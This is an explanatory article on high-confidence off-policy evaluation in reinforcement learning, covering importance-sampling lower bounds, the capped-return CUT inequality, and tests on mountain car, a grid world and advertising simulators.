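# High-confidence off-policy evaluation: lower bounds on an untried policy's return

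## Judging a new policy from old data

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a statistical method from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines can learn to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow. The method uses records of what older decision rules did to compute a lower bound on the average result of a new, untried rule, at a confidence level the user chooses. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the method and reports tests on a simulator fitted to traffic from a large company's website. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), gives a fuller account.

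The need to judge a new policy from old data arises wherever some way of deciding is already in use. A company keeps logs from a system that chooses which advertisement each visitor gets, or a clinic keeps case records from doctors who follow some pattern of treatment. An engineer runs a learning algorithm on those records and obtains a new rule that may be better. Trying the rule would show whether it is, but a bad one costs the company money and may kill patients at the clinic. Learning algorithms also have a reputation for being brittle and needing expert tuning and some luck, so the people in charge have reason to hesitate. Thomas and colleagues list news recommendation, patient diagnosis, the control of neural prostheses and automatic anesthesia among the applications that such worries hold back.

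### The task

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its situations, actions and rewards in order; for the advertiser, that could be one visitor's features, the advertisements shown and the clicks. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, sometimes with later rewards discounted, and the method rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

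return = (total reward − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

Thomas illustrates this with a small grid that a machine crosses in at most 100 moves, collecting penalties and bonuses. Even without studying the grid closely, one can tell that the total lies between −1,000 and 109. These limits are safe but loose, so quite different policies end up close together on the new scale. A policy that moves at random collects about −72 on average, which becomes 0.836, while a much better policy collects about −2, which becomes 0.900.

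The behavior policy is the one that produced the recorded data, and there may be several. The evaluation policy is the new one. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's average return from data that other policies produced. Write π for the evaluation policy, ρ(π) for its true average return, and D for the data, a set of trajectories each labeled with the policy behind it. The user picks an error rate δ, say 0.05. The task is to find a procedure Λ that turns the data into a number such that

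Pr( ρ(π) ≥ Λ(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A procedure that always outputs 0 would meet this condition, because no average return is below 0. A good procedure meets it while giving the highest lower bound it can.

The probability in that formula comes from the randomness in which trajectories ended up in the logs. If many researchers each collected fresh logs and used the same procedure to compute a 95 percent lower bound, at most 5 percent of them, in the long run, would get a number above the new policy's true average. Suppose one researcher gets 0.8. The correct report is that 0.8 is a 95 percent confidence lower bound. Thomas warns against saying that the policy will score at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because once the data are in, 0.8 and the true average are both fixed numbers, and the average either reaches 0.8 or does not. The formula also treats π and δ as fixed before the data arrive, so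 it does not cover a policy that someone picked because its bound looked good on the same logs.

Thomas distinguishes between exact and approximate methods. Exact methods keep the error rate at or below δ whenever the environment fits the stated model. Approximate methods usually need less data, but their error rate is only meant to be close to δ.

Businesses wanted such a bound well before 2015. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) worked with a mail-order clothing firm that had to decide who should receive each catalog. They observed that a firm considering a new mailing policy would like a profit forecast with confidence bounds. To model the customers, they sorted 1.72 million people into 64 states by how recently, how often and how expensively each had bought. They then estimated from the records how customers moved between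 states and used those estimates to compute long-run profit. The computation inverts a matrix, so errors in the estimated movements add bias as well as variance to the profit estimate. Mannor and colleagues used a second-order Taylor approximation to derive formulas for both effects.

The true movement probabilities and rewards in those formulas are unknown, so estimates replace them and the resulting intervals are approximate. The intervals also apply only to finite sets of states and actions, and only to actions that the firm had already tried in a given state. Most other off-policy methods gave a single estimate with no bound. Thomas and colleagues wrote that existing methods offered no confidence bounds, which was slightly too strong, since the dissertation lists the catalog study and 2013 work by Léon Bottou and colleagues as earlier attempts.

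### Reweighting old trajectories

The 2015 method needs no model of the customers, the patients or the grid. It uses importance sampling, a classical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied the technique to reinforcement learning and studied whether its estimates are unbiased and converge to the true value, but they did not give confidence bounds.

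The idea is to count a trajectory more heavily if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one did. Let b be the behavior policy, and let h be a trajectory with situations s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, … The probability of h under the new policy is a long product:

Pr(h | π) = d(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(r₁, s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · …

Here d is the chance of starting in s₁, and T is the chance that the environment answers an action with a given reward and next situation. Both are unknown. But the probability of h under b contains exactly the same d and T, because the environment responds to the action and not to the policy behind it. Dividing one product by the other removes them:

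weight(h) = Pr(h | π) / Pr(h | b) = π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/b(a₂ | s₂) × …

The remaining terms on the right-hand side are all known if the logs include the old policy's probabilities. Thomas proves that the cancellation also holds when the policy's input covers only part of the environment's true state, as is normal for a website or a clinic.

The importance-weighted return of a trajectory is its weight times its return. Its expected value under the old policy is the sum, over all trajectories h, of Pr(h | b) × weight(h) × return(h). Pr(h | b) cancels the denominator of the weight, which leaves the sum of Pr(h | π) × return(h), and that is ρ(π). Each old trajectory therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return.

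In a two-step example, each step has two possible actions, A and B. The old policy picks B with probability 0.2, and the new one picks it with probability 0.8. The return is 1 for the sequence B, B and 0 for any other sequence.

| Actions | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
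| B, A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The plain average of the old returns tends to 0.04, the old policy's score. The average of the weighted returns tends to 0.04 × 16 = 0.64, the new policy's true score.

### Actions the old policy never took

The weight never involves division by zero, because the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action in the logs. But if the new policy sometimes takes actions that the old one had no chance of taking, some trajectories that count toward ρ(π) cannot appear in the data, so their terms are missing from the sum.

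Each missing term is a probability times a return. Neither can be negative when the worst return is 0, so leaving terms out can lower the expected estimate but not raise it, as Thomas and colleagues prove in an appendix. A valid lower bound on the expected estimate is therefore also a valid lower bound on ρ(π). The guarantee holds even if the old policy has no randomness, though the bound may then be too low to be useful.

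This works because of the rescaling. Suppose instead that B, B returns −1, every other sequence returns 0, and the old policy always chooses A. The new policy's true average is −0.64, but the logs contain only A, A with a return of 0, so the estimate without rescaling is 0, which is far too high. Rescaling changes a return of −1 to 0 and a return of 0 to 1, which makes the new policy's true average 0.36. The sequence A, A now has a return of 1 and a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the estimate is 0.04, which is poor but safe because it is too low rather than too high.

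### What the data must satisfy

Calculating the weights requires the probability that the old policy gave to each action it took. A program that chooses advertisements partly at random can log these probabilities as it runs, but doctors cannot. Precup and colleagues noted that for complex agents the behavior policy may be unknown, or may depend on more than the current state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains the problem in causal terms, using an example in which a family's recorded needs determine how many home visits it gets. The number of visits may depend on anything in the record, but not on an unrecorded family risk that also affects how the child turns out, because the recorded probabilities would then be the wrong ones to divide by.

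Trajectories must be independent, so one visitor's episode must not influence another's. They can come from different policies, because each is weighted against the policy that produced it. Episodes must have a maximum length, which excludes processes that never end, and rewards must have known limits. Both are needed to establish the lowest and highest possible totals, which are used for rescaling.

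The environment must also stay the same between episodes, and between the time the logs are collected and the time the new policy is used. Thomas gives two examples where this would fail. As a robot wears, data from its early life no longer describe how it moves. As bacteria become resistant to a drug, old case records make a treatment policy that relies on the drug look better than it now is. Any method that learns from the past needs some assumption of this kind, but the formula for Λ includes no check that it holds.

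### Unbiased but unstable

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many sets of logs, but it can be far off for any one set. With 25 trajectories from the two-step example, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of them is B, B, in which case the estimate is 0. There is about a 38 percent chance of exactly one B, B, which gives the correct estimate of 0.64. In the remaining 26 percent of cases, the estimate is 1.28 or more, although no policy can average above 1. For someone who wants a lower bound, only the overestimates are dangerous.

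Longer episodes make this far worse because the ratios multiply. If the same two policies run for 20 steps and choose B every time, the weight is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose again that only choosing B at every step earns a reward. The new policy does this about 1.2 percent of the time, and the old one about once in 95 trillion trajectories. The estimate's expected value is still exactly right, but with any realistic amount of data the estimate will be 0.

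Less contrived cases behave much the same way. In Rawat's engine-replacement problem, the old policy decides by coin toss in each of four periods and the new policy follows a fixed rule, so each step multiplies the weight by either 2 or 0. Only one of the twelve logged trajectories follows the rule throughout. It gets a weight of 16 and supplies the entire estimate, which is 2.97 without rescaling, against a true value of 2.05. In the home-visit simulation, the exact variance of the weights is 2.8 over four steps and 5.8 billion over 64. When the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, the figure for 64 steps was smaller than the figure for 32, although the true variance is about 80,000 times larger at 64 steps. The trajectories responsible for the larger variance were too rare to appear in the sample, so nothing in it showed how unreliable the estimate was.

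On the grid, the weighted average was accurate for one pair of policies but not for another. Thomas used 500,000 trajectories from the random policy to evaluate the better one, and the weighted average was 0.900, correct to three decimals. About 70 percent of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, though, and the largest was 68. For the other pair, one trajectory accounted for more than half of the expected value. The new policy would produce it about half the time, but its probability under the old policy was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. It never appeared in four million trajectories, so the estimate stayed far below the true value of 0.97.

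A guarantee based on such an average must allow for weighted returns that do not appear in the logs. In the first grid comparison, the random policy gives each of four moves a probability of 0.25, so one step can multiply the weight by nearly 4 and a hundred steps by nearly 4¹⁰⁰. The tightest upper bound that Thomas could compute in advance for the weighted returns was about 8.9 × 10⁵⁹.

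## How capping large values gives a usable bound

A concentration inequality is a theorem that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It gives a lower bound on μ, the new policy's true average return, by subtracting a margin for sampling error from the average of n importance-weighted returns X₁, …, Xₙ. In the best-known inequalities, part of that margin is proportional to b, the largest possible weighted return. This matters little when b is 1, but it makes the bound worthless when b is 8.9 × 10⁵⁹. Thomas and colleagues examined three existing inequalities and changed one of them so that it no longer depends on b.

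### Three existing inequalities

The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality uses only the sample average and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ mean(X) − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved an inequality that also uses the sample variance V:

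μ ≥ mean(X) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ).

They began with an older inequality that contains the true variance and replaced it with an upper limit calculated from the sample. Either step can fail, so each gets half of the error rate δ, which is why the logarithm contains 2/δ instead of 1/δ. The range b is now divided by n − 1 instead of √n, so it matters much less when n is large. In very small samples, however, the new bound is looser than Chernoff-Hoeffding. At δ = 0.05, the range term alone is larger than the whole Chernoff-Hoeffding margin until n reaches about 50.

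The third inequality comes from a 1969 paper by Anderson, with a constant that Massart improved in 1990. Sort the values so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ, and let z₀ = 0. Then

μ ≥ zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) · min{ 1, i/n + ε }, where ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

and the sum runs from i = 0 to n − 1. The formula contains the largest observed value, zₙ, but not b. Rearranging the sum gives a simpler description: set the largest values to zero, up to a share ε of the sample, and take the average of the result. The price is a stricter condition on the data. The other two inequalities need only independent values, but Anderson-Massart needs values that all have the same distribution, so all the trajectories must come from a single behavior policy.

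The two-step example from the previous section illustrates all three. Suppose 400 of 10,000 logged trajectories are B, B, each with a weighted return of 16, and the rest have a weighted return of 0. The sample average is 0.64, b is 16, and the 95 percent lower bounds are as follows.

| Inequality | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | 0.444 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.541 |
| Anderson-Massart | 0.423 |

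*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) states that Anderson's intervals are strictly tighter than Hoeffding's. Anderson's bound is looser in the table only because the version above uses ln(2/δ), while Chernoff-Hoeffding uses ln(1/δ). With the same logarithm, the two bounds would be equal in this example, because Chernoff-Hoeffding in effect assumes that every value in the removed share is as large as b, which is true here.

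All three bounds are usable at two steps. In the 20-step version, b is about 1.1 trillion, and 10,000 trajectories will almost certainly all give zeros. Chernoff-Hoeffding then gives a lower bound of about −13 billion, and empirical Bernstein gives about −950 million. Anderson-Massart gives 0, which is no worse than having no data.

Thomas also tried a fourth inequality, designed for data with occasional huge values, which replaces the average with the median of several group averages. But it requires the true variance, and the available method for bounding the variance from a sample again depends on b.

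### Capping the values first

Thomas and colleagues wanted the general tightness of the empirical Bernstein inequality without its dependence on b. They achieve this in their Theorem 1, which the dissertation calls the collapsed upper tail (CUT) inequality, by altering the data before applying Maurer and Pontil's result.

Fix a number c > 0 without looking at the data, and replace each weighted return with

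Yᵢ = min{ Xᵢ, c }.

With c = 100, a weighted return of 316 becomes 100, and one of 0.3 stays the same. Capping never raises a value, so it cannot raise the expected value, and E[Yᵢ] ≤ E[Xᵢ] ≤ μ. Any lower bound on the true average of the capped values is therefore also a lower bound on μ.

The next step is to divide by c. The rescaled values Zᵢ = Yᵢ/c lie between 0 and 1, which is the range that Maurer and Pontil's theorem covers. Their theorem puts an upper limit on a true average, whereas a lower limit is needed here, so the proof applies it to 1 − Zᵢ. An upper limit on the average of 1 − Zᵢ is a lower limit on the average of Zᵢ, and the flip leaves the variance unchanged. With probability at least 1 − δ,

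E[mean(Z)] ≥ mean(Z) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V_Z ln(2/δ) / n ),

where V_Z is the sample variance of the rescaled values. Multiplying both sides by c undoes the scaling. The left side becomes the true average of the capped values, which is at most μ, so

μ ≥ mean(Y) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ),

where V is now the sample variance of the capped values. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the sequel to the first paper, use the bound in this one-threshold form. It is the empirical Bernstein formula with c in place of b, and setting c = b recovers the original. Nobody has to work out the largest possible weighted return any more, a task that can take expert knowledge of the application.

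The theorem also allows a different cap cᵢ for each trajectory. This matters in principle when the logs come from several behavior policies, because the possible range of the weighted returns then differs from policy to policy. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, of which one can reach 100 and the others at most 0.1. The range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality is then 8.7 at δ = 0.05, because a single b has to cover every value. The Chernoff-Hoeffding margin is about 1.2. (The dissertation prints 0.01, because its calculation divides by n once too often.)

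When the caps differ, undoing the scaling is less simple because each value has its own divisor. Every weighted return has an expected value of at most μ, so the expected value of mean(Z) is at most μ times the average of 1/cᵢ. Dividing a lower bound on that expected value by the average of 1/cᵢ therefore gives a lower bound on μ. Because the theorem doesn't require the weighted returns' expected values to equal μ, it also covers logs from a policy that never takes some of the new policy's actions. In practice, Thomas and colleagues use one cap for all trajectories.

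Capping extreme values is an old idea that statisticians call Winsorization. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, trace truncated importance sampling to a 2008 paper by Ionides, and their results help explain why it works. Under their error bound for the ordinary weighted average, when the weights have finite variance, raising confidence from 95 to 99.5 percent at the same accuracy takes ten times as many samples. They also constructed cases in which the error is as large as the bound allows, so a better proof would not remove the problem. In the capped formula above, δ appears only inside a logarithm, so the same change takes about 1.6 times as many samples if c and V stay the same.

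A lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average, but *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that an upper bound on the capped average may fall below the true average. To get an upper bound, Thomas suggests replacing each return R with 1 − R before weighting. A lower bound of 0.3 on the new policy's average of 1 − R is then an upper bound of 0.7 on its average return.

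### What a high cap costs

Suppose we have 10,000 trajectories, and capping their values at 10 gives an average of 0.5 and a variance of 1. With δ = 0.05, the range term is 0.009 and the variance term is 0.027, so the lower bound is about 0.464.

Suppose that raising the cap to 1,000 lets in a few larger values, so that the average rises to 0.51 and the variance to 4. The variance term doubles to 0.054, but the range term grows a hundredfold, to 0.861, and the bound falls to about −0.41. The higher cap raises the average by 0.01 but widens the margin by 0.88. Bringing the range term back to 0.009 would take about a million trajectories.

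A cap can also be too low. In the two-step example, every nonzero weighted return is 16, so a cap of 1 reduces the capped average from 0.64 to 0.04 and the lower bound from 0.541 to 0.034. The best cap in this example is 16, which leaves every return unchanged. Capping helps when rare large values add little to the average compared with what they add to the range.

The best cap also depends on the amount of data. Thomas plotted the lower bound against the cap c for samples of 2 to 32,768 values from a skewed distribution with a mean of 100. The best c changed with the sample size, and a cap that was too high weakened the bound most when there were few values. Liang and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for larger samples, where variance is less of a problem and the bias from truncation matters more.

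### Choosing the cap on separate data

The proof treats c as a constant. If c depends on the same values that go into the bound, two steps of the proof fail. The rescaled values are no longer independent, because they share a divisor that depends on all of them, and the expected value of Yᵢ/c is no longer the expected value of Yᵢ divided by c. Trying many caps on one sample and keeping the highest bound also tends to select one that is high by luck.

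Thomas and colleagues therefore split the trajectories into two parts and use the smaller part to choose c. For each candidate, they calculate the average and variance of the capped values in that part, then put them into the formula with the number of trajectories in the larger part to predict the bound that the larger part would give. They take the c with the highest prediction and calculate the actual bound from the larger part alone. The chosen c is still random, but it does not depend on the values used to calculate the bound, so the theorem applies. When there are several behavior policies, they divide each policy's trajectories in the same proportion. They also rule out caps below 1, since the true average lies between 0 and 1.

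An unlucky choice of c lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it, so the size of the split affects only how useful the result is. The first paper uses 1/20 of the trajectories to choose c. The evaluation chapter of the dissertation uses 1/5 because this wastes at most a fifth of the data. Neither fraction comes from theory, and the first paper calls its scheme ad hoc. Thomas describes a better procedure, which would move trajectories into the smaller part one at a time until improving c further no longer justified losing more data, but he leaves the stopping rule to future work.

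### From a required level to a confidence

Sometimes the user starts from a level of performance, such as the current policy's average return, and wants to know how confident the data allow them to be that the new policy reaches it. The formula can run backwards. Write m for the required level, and let

A = 7c / (3(n − 1)), B = √( 2V / n ), x = √( ln(2/δ) ).

Setting the lower bound equal to m gives a quadratic equation in x, Ax² + Bx = mean(Y) − m, with the solution

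x = ( −B + √( B² + 4A(mean(Y) − m) ) ) / (2A).

If x is real and positive, the confidence that μ ≥ m is 1 − min{ 1, 2 exp(−x²) }. Otherwise the confidence is 0, which is always the case when m is at or above the capped average.

In the example with c = 10, the confidence that the new policy averages at least 0.45 is about 99.6 percent. For 0.48 it is only about 51 percent, although the capped average is 0.5. If the user fixes the target return m in advance and the new policy's average return is below m, the chance of getting a confidence of 95 percent or more is at most 5 percent.

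### An earlier method that discards large weights

Bottou and colleagues had independently reached a similar method in an article published in 2013 and circulated in 2012 as *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*. They also worked on advertising, and wanted to know how an ad placement system would have performed with different settings. They too limited the large values and then applied Maurer and Pontil's inequality, but they limited the weights instead of the weighted returns, and they set a large weight to zero instead of reducing it to the threshold. With a threshold of 100, a trajectory with a weight of 316 and a return of 1 counts as 100 under capping and as 0 under their rule.

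Setting weights above a threshold to zero is also safe for a lower bound, since it can only reduce the average of nonnegative values. Bottou and colleagues used the fifth-largest weight in the data as the threshold, which they found gave very consistent results, and applied the inequality as if that number had been fixed beforehand. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data. Their bound is therefore approximate, though choosing the threshold from separate data would fix this.

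Unlike the CUT inequality, the method of Bottou and colleagues also gives an upper bound from the same calculation. If the old policy could have produced every trajectory the new one can, the weights have an expected value of 1. Suppose the remaining weights average 0.9 after the large ones are set to zero. The discarded trajectories then have a probability of about 0.1 under the new policy, and with returns of at most 1 they can add at most about 0.1 to its average return. Bottou and colleagues used this to decide what data to collect. If the discarded trajectories could contribute a lot, the data needs to be collected in a different way, whereas a wide sampling margin only requires more data of the same kind.

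Thomas compared the two methods on the grid problem, using the same weighted returns for both. The CUT inequality gave the higher lower bound in every experiment, even though it is exact and the other method is not. Thomas suggests that the better choice of threshold explains the difference, but capping large values instead of setting them to zero may also contribute, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

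### The mountain-car comparison

Thomas and colleagues tested the inequalities on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each episode had at most 20 steps. They made the new policy by adjusting the old one, which performed poorly, in a direction that should improve it. They then generated 100,000 trajectories with the old policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316.

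| Inequality | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|
| CUT (Theorem 1) | 0.154 |
| Anderson-Massart | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The two negative bounds are due to b. To calculate it, Thomas and colleagues searched for the situation and action with the highest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and assumed that this ratio could occur at every step. A ratio of just under 3 gives a maximum in the billions after 20 steps. The paper gives the maximum as about 10⁹·⁴, or 2.5 billion, while both negative bounds imply about 1.5 billion. Either value puts both bounds far below zero, so the discrepancy does not affect the ranking. Even with the smaller value, the range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality would not fall below the sample average until there were nearly 70 billion trajectories.

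The Anderson-Massart bound does not depend on b, but it loses most of the average. With 100,000 trajectories at this confidence level, it sets about 430 of the largest weighted returns to zero, which lowers the result from 0.191 to 0.055. Those 430 trajectories, fewer than one in 200, must therefore have supplied about 71 percent of the average. Capping keeps part of each of these returns. The best cap was around 100, so even the largest weighted return counted for nearly a third of its value, and the range term was only about 0.009.

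That result came from one data set and one pair of policies. Thomas later ran a different version of mountain car, with episodes of up to 100 steps. The new policy reached the goal in 7 steps on average, compared with 28 for the old one. Averaged over 100 trials, the CUT inequality again gave the highest bound of the exact methods, followed by Anderson-Massart. The inequalities that depend on b gave much lower bounds. The CUT inequality also did best in almost every case on the grid. Anderson-Massart sometimes beat it when there were few trajectories, but both bounds were then too low to be of much practical use.

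## What the advertising tests showed, and tighter bounds since

Mountain car is a toy problem with frequent rewards. Thomas and colleagues also tested their bound on advertising, where rewards are rare and a small improvement is worth money.

### The first advertising test

Thomas and colleagues used data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day and used Adobe Target to choose which advertisement each visitor saw. They fitted a simulator to this data with a proprietary in-house tool. The simulator describes each user with 31 numbers. At each step, a policy picks one of two broad classes of advertisement, the user clicks or does not, and the 31 numbers change. Each trajectory has 20 steps, and its total reward is the number of clicks. Users click on about 0.38 percent of steps, so more than 90 percent of trajectories contain no clicks.

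The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. The new policy, produced by one of Adobe's learning algorithms, averaged about 0.086, or 12 percent more. Thomas and colleagues found these averages by running each policy in the simulator for a million trajectories, which a company could not do with an untried policy on its website. They then calculated lower bounds for the new policy.

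| Trajectories used | 95 percent lower bound (clicks per trajectory) |
|---|---|
| 2 million from the old policy | 0.077 |
| 5 million from the old policy | 0.0803 |
| 5 million from the old policy, 1 million from the new | 0.081 |

With 2 million trajectories, the bound was just above the old policy's average. That is evidence of an improvement, but the improvement could be less than 1 percent, which may be too small to justify switching. Thomas and colleagues therefore collected 3 million more trajectories, after which the bound was 5 percent above the old average. Finally, they deployed the new policy in the simulator, not on the live website, and added a million of its trajectories to the data. The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 is more than nine times the new policy's true average.

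At 2 million trajectories, the bound of 0.077 exceeded the old policy's average of 0.0765 by only 0.0005. Thomas and colleagues averaged the bounds over ten repetitions, and the largest standard deviation on their plot was 0.002, four times that margin. A company with a different set of 2 million trajectories might have got a bound below the old average. Still, the older inequalities did worse, and Chernoff-Hoeffding never gave a bound above −22.

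Pooling also loosens the bound in the last row of the table. The million trajectories from the new policy have a weight of exactly 1, so they vary much less than reweighted ones. The same formula applied to them alone would give a bound of about 0.085 if clicks are roughly independent, and about 0.082 even with the largest variance possible. Adding the 5 million older trajectories lowers the bound because the average counts every trajectory equally. A lower cap for the new policy's trajectories would have let them count for more.

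### A second company and a different estimator

Thomas ran a second test for the dissertation, with a simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 20 company. This simulator represents each user with 10 numbers, and its trajectories have 10 steps because few visitors returned to the site more than ten times. The old policy's click rate was 0.00432 per step and the new policy's was about 0.00496, 15 percent higher.

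Thomas used 100,000 trajectories, a realistic amount for this company. The old policy produced 90 percent of them, and a policy that picked between the two classes at random produced the other 10 percent. The random policy had a click rate of 0.0027. Companies often show random advertisements to a small share of users to make later analysis easier. The 95 percent lower bound was 0.00447, about 3 percent above the old policy's rate.

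The second test also used a different estimator. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the whole return by the ratios from every step. A click at step 2 is then multiplied by the ratios from steps 3 to 10, although later advertisements cannot have caused it. Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues introduced, multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

estimate = Σₜ rₜ × π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ)/b(aₜ | sₜ)

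If every ratio is 2, a click at step 2 has a weight of 4 instead of 1,024. The estimate is still unbiased.

On the grid from the first section, where ordinary weighted returns reached 68, the per-decision estimates all fell between about 0.80 and 1.60. But most rewards on the grid are negative, and a large weight on a negative reward could produce an estimate near −10⁵⁸. The capped bound requires values that cannot fall below 0, so Thomas raises every reward by a constant that makes the lowest possible reward 0, applies the weights, and then removes the constant's known contribution. With this shift, the largest estimate on the grid was about 60, so most of the improvement was lost. The advertising problem needs no shift because its lowest reward is already 0.

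Even so, the per-decision weights improved the advertising bounds only slightly, so they do not explain why 100,000 trajectories were enough here when the first test took 2 million. Shorter episodes probably helped, and the old and new policies may have been more alike. With 100,000 trajectories from the new policy itself, the formula would give a bound of about 0.0046 if clicks are roughly independent, so reweighting lowered the bound only a little in this test. In the first test, reweighting accounted for most of the gap between the bound and the true average.

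Outside researchers cannot rerun either test from the published descriptions, because the simulators came from a proprietary tool and Thomas does not name the companies.

### Plotting confidence against return

A single 95 percent bound omits information a manager may want, such as how likely a large loss is. Thomas therefore calculated the confidence for every possible level of return and drew the results as a curve, which he calls a risk quantification plot. The plot for the second company also marks the old policy's click rate and a best estimate of the new policy's, 0.00484. That estimate is 12 percent above the old rate, although the dissertation reports an 8 percent improvement.

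Each point on the curve is valid on its own, but the stated confidence does not apply to all the points at once, so a manager has to choose which point to use before seeing the curve. Thomas wrote in 2015 that researchers at Adobe were using these plots to evaluate new policies and were working to transfer the technology to the product team.

### Exact and approximate bounds

An exact bound must hold for every distribution that fits its assumptions, including very unfavorable ones, so for most real data it is lower than it needs to be. Thomas compared the exact bounds with two standard approximations.

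Student's t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true in large samples. The lower bound is

μ ≥ mean(X) − t √( V / n ),

where t is about 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and a large n. In the earlier example of 10,000 capped values with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the t-test gives 0.484, compared with 0.464 from the exact formula. Thomas argues that with hundreds of thousands of trajectories, assuming a normal average may matter less than assuming that the environment never changes.

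The bootstrap estimates how much the average varies by resampling the data. It draws n trajectories at random, with replacement, from the n logged ones, calculates their average, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the lower bound is the value that 5 percent of these averages fall below. Thomas used a version called BCa, which also corrects for bias and skew. Medical researchers often use BCa, but it doesn't guarantee the stated confidence level for a finite sample, because the logs may not represent the full range of outcomes.

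Thomas tested both approximations on a skewed distribution, with a million trials at each of several sample sizes from 5 to 2,000. The exact bounds never exceeded the true average. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent for the smallest samples and approached 5 percent as the samples grew. Its lower bound tends to be low because a sample that misses the rare large values has a low average, while a sample that includes one has a high variance as well as a high average. BCa's error rate was slightly above 5 percent for most sample sizes.

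### Weighted estimates and their drift

Thomas got the tightest approximate bounds by also changing the estimator. Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. Suppose that, of 25 trajectories from the two-step example, two are B, B, eight have one A and one B, and fifteen are A, A. The ordinary estimate is 32/25 = 1.28. The weights add up to about 40.9, so the weighted estimate is 32/40.9, or about 0.78. A weighted estimate always lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights are.

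Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, is biased. With only one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's own return, which is an unbiased estimate of the old policy's average return, not the new policy's. The estimate converges to the new policy's average as the number of trajectories grows, but it can stay close to the old policy's when there are few trajectories or the weights are very uneven.

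This is harmless for a lower bound if the new policy is better, since the estimate is then too low. Thomas says this is why the best estimate in the second advertising test was 0.00484 when the true rate was 0.00496. If the new policy is worse, the estimate is too high. On the grid, Thomas used data from a policy with an average return of about 0.97 to evaluate a worse one. With few trajectories, even the average lower bound was above the worse policy's true return. But the bounds seldom exceeded the better policy's return, so they would seldom have led anyone to mistake the worse policy for an improvement.

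Across the grid, mountain-car and second advertising experiments, the exact methods had error rates near zero, while the t-test and BCa with unbiased weights had rates around 5 percent. BCa with weighted per-decision estimates always gave the tightest bounds. Its error rate was also around 5 percent when the new policy was better, but well above that when the new policy was worse and data were scarce. Thomas repeated each experiment only 100 times, so a method with a true error rate of 5 percent could easily produce anywhere from 1 to 9 errors. That many repetitions is enough to detect an approximate method that fails badly, but too few to tell an error rate of 4 percent from one of 7 percent.

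### Bootstrapping with learned models

Importance sampling gives each trajectory a single weight, so a trajectory with a tiny weight contributes almost nothing, whereas a learned model of the environment can use every step of it. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) resampled the logged trajectories, fitted a model to each resample, and simulated the new policy in each model. They used the low end of the simulated average returns as the lower bound. Their second method starts from weighted per-decision estimates and uses a model only to reduce random variation, so a wrong model does not make the estimate wrong given enough data.

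On mountain car, with a random old policy, both methods needed fewer trajectories to come close to the true value than bootstraps based on importance sampling alone. Over 400 repetitions, their error rates were mostly well below 5 percent, though every method could exceed 5 percent with only two trajectories. Hanna and colleagues excluded bounds that were too high from the plotted averages, because including them could make a method look tighter when it was only making more errors.

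In a second problem, a moving point must avoid cliffs. When Hanna and colleagues fitted a model of the wrong mathematical form, the purely model-based bound settled below the true value as data increased. That error was safe, but a wrong model can also make the bound settle above the true value, which would be unsafe. The researchers derived a limit on the model's error, but it grows with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound.

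Hanna and colleagues still recommend exact methods when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data. Learned models are most useful when importance sampling cannot work, as with medical records where the doctors' treatment probabilities are unknown.

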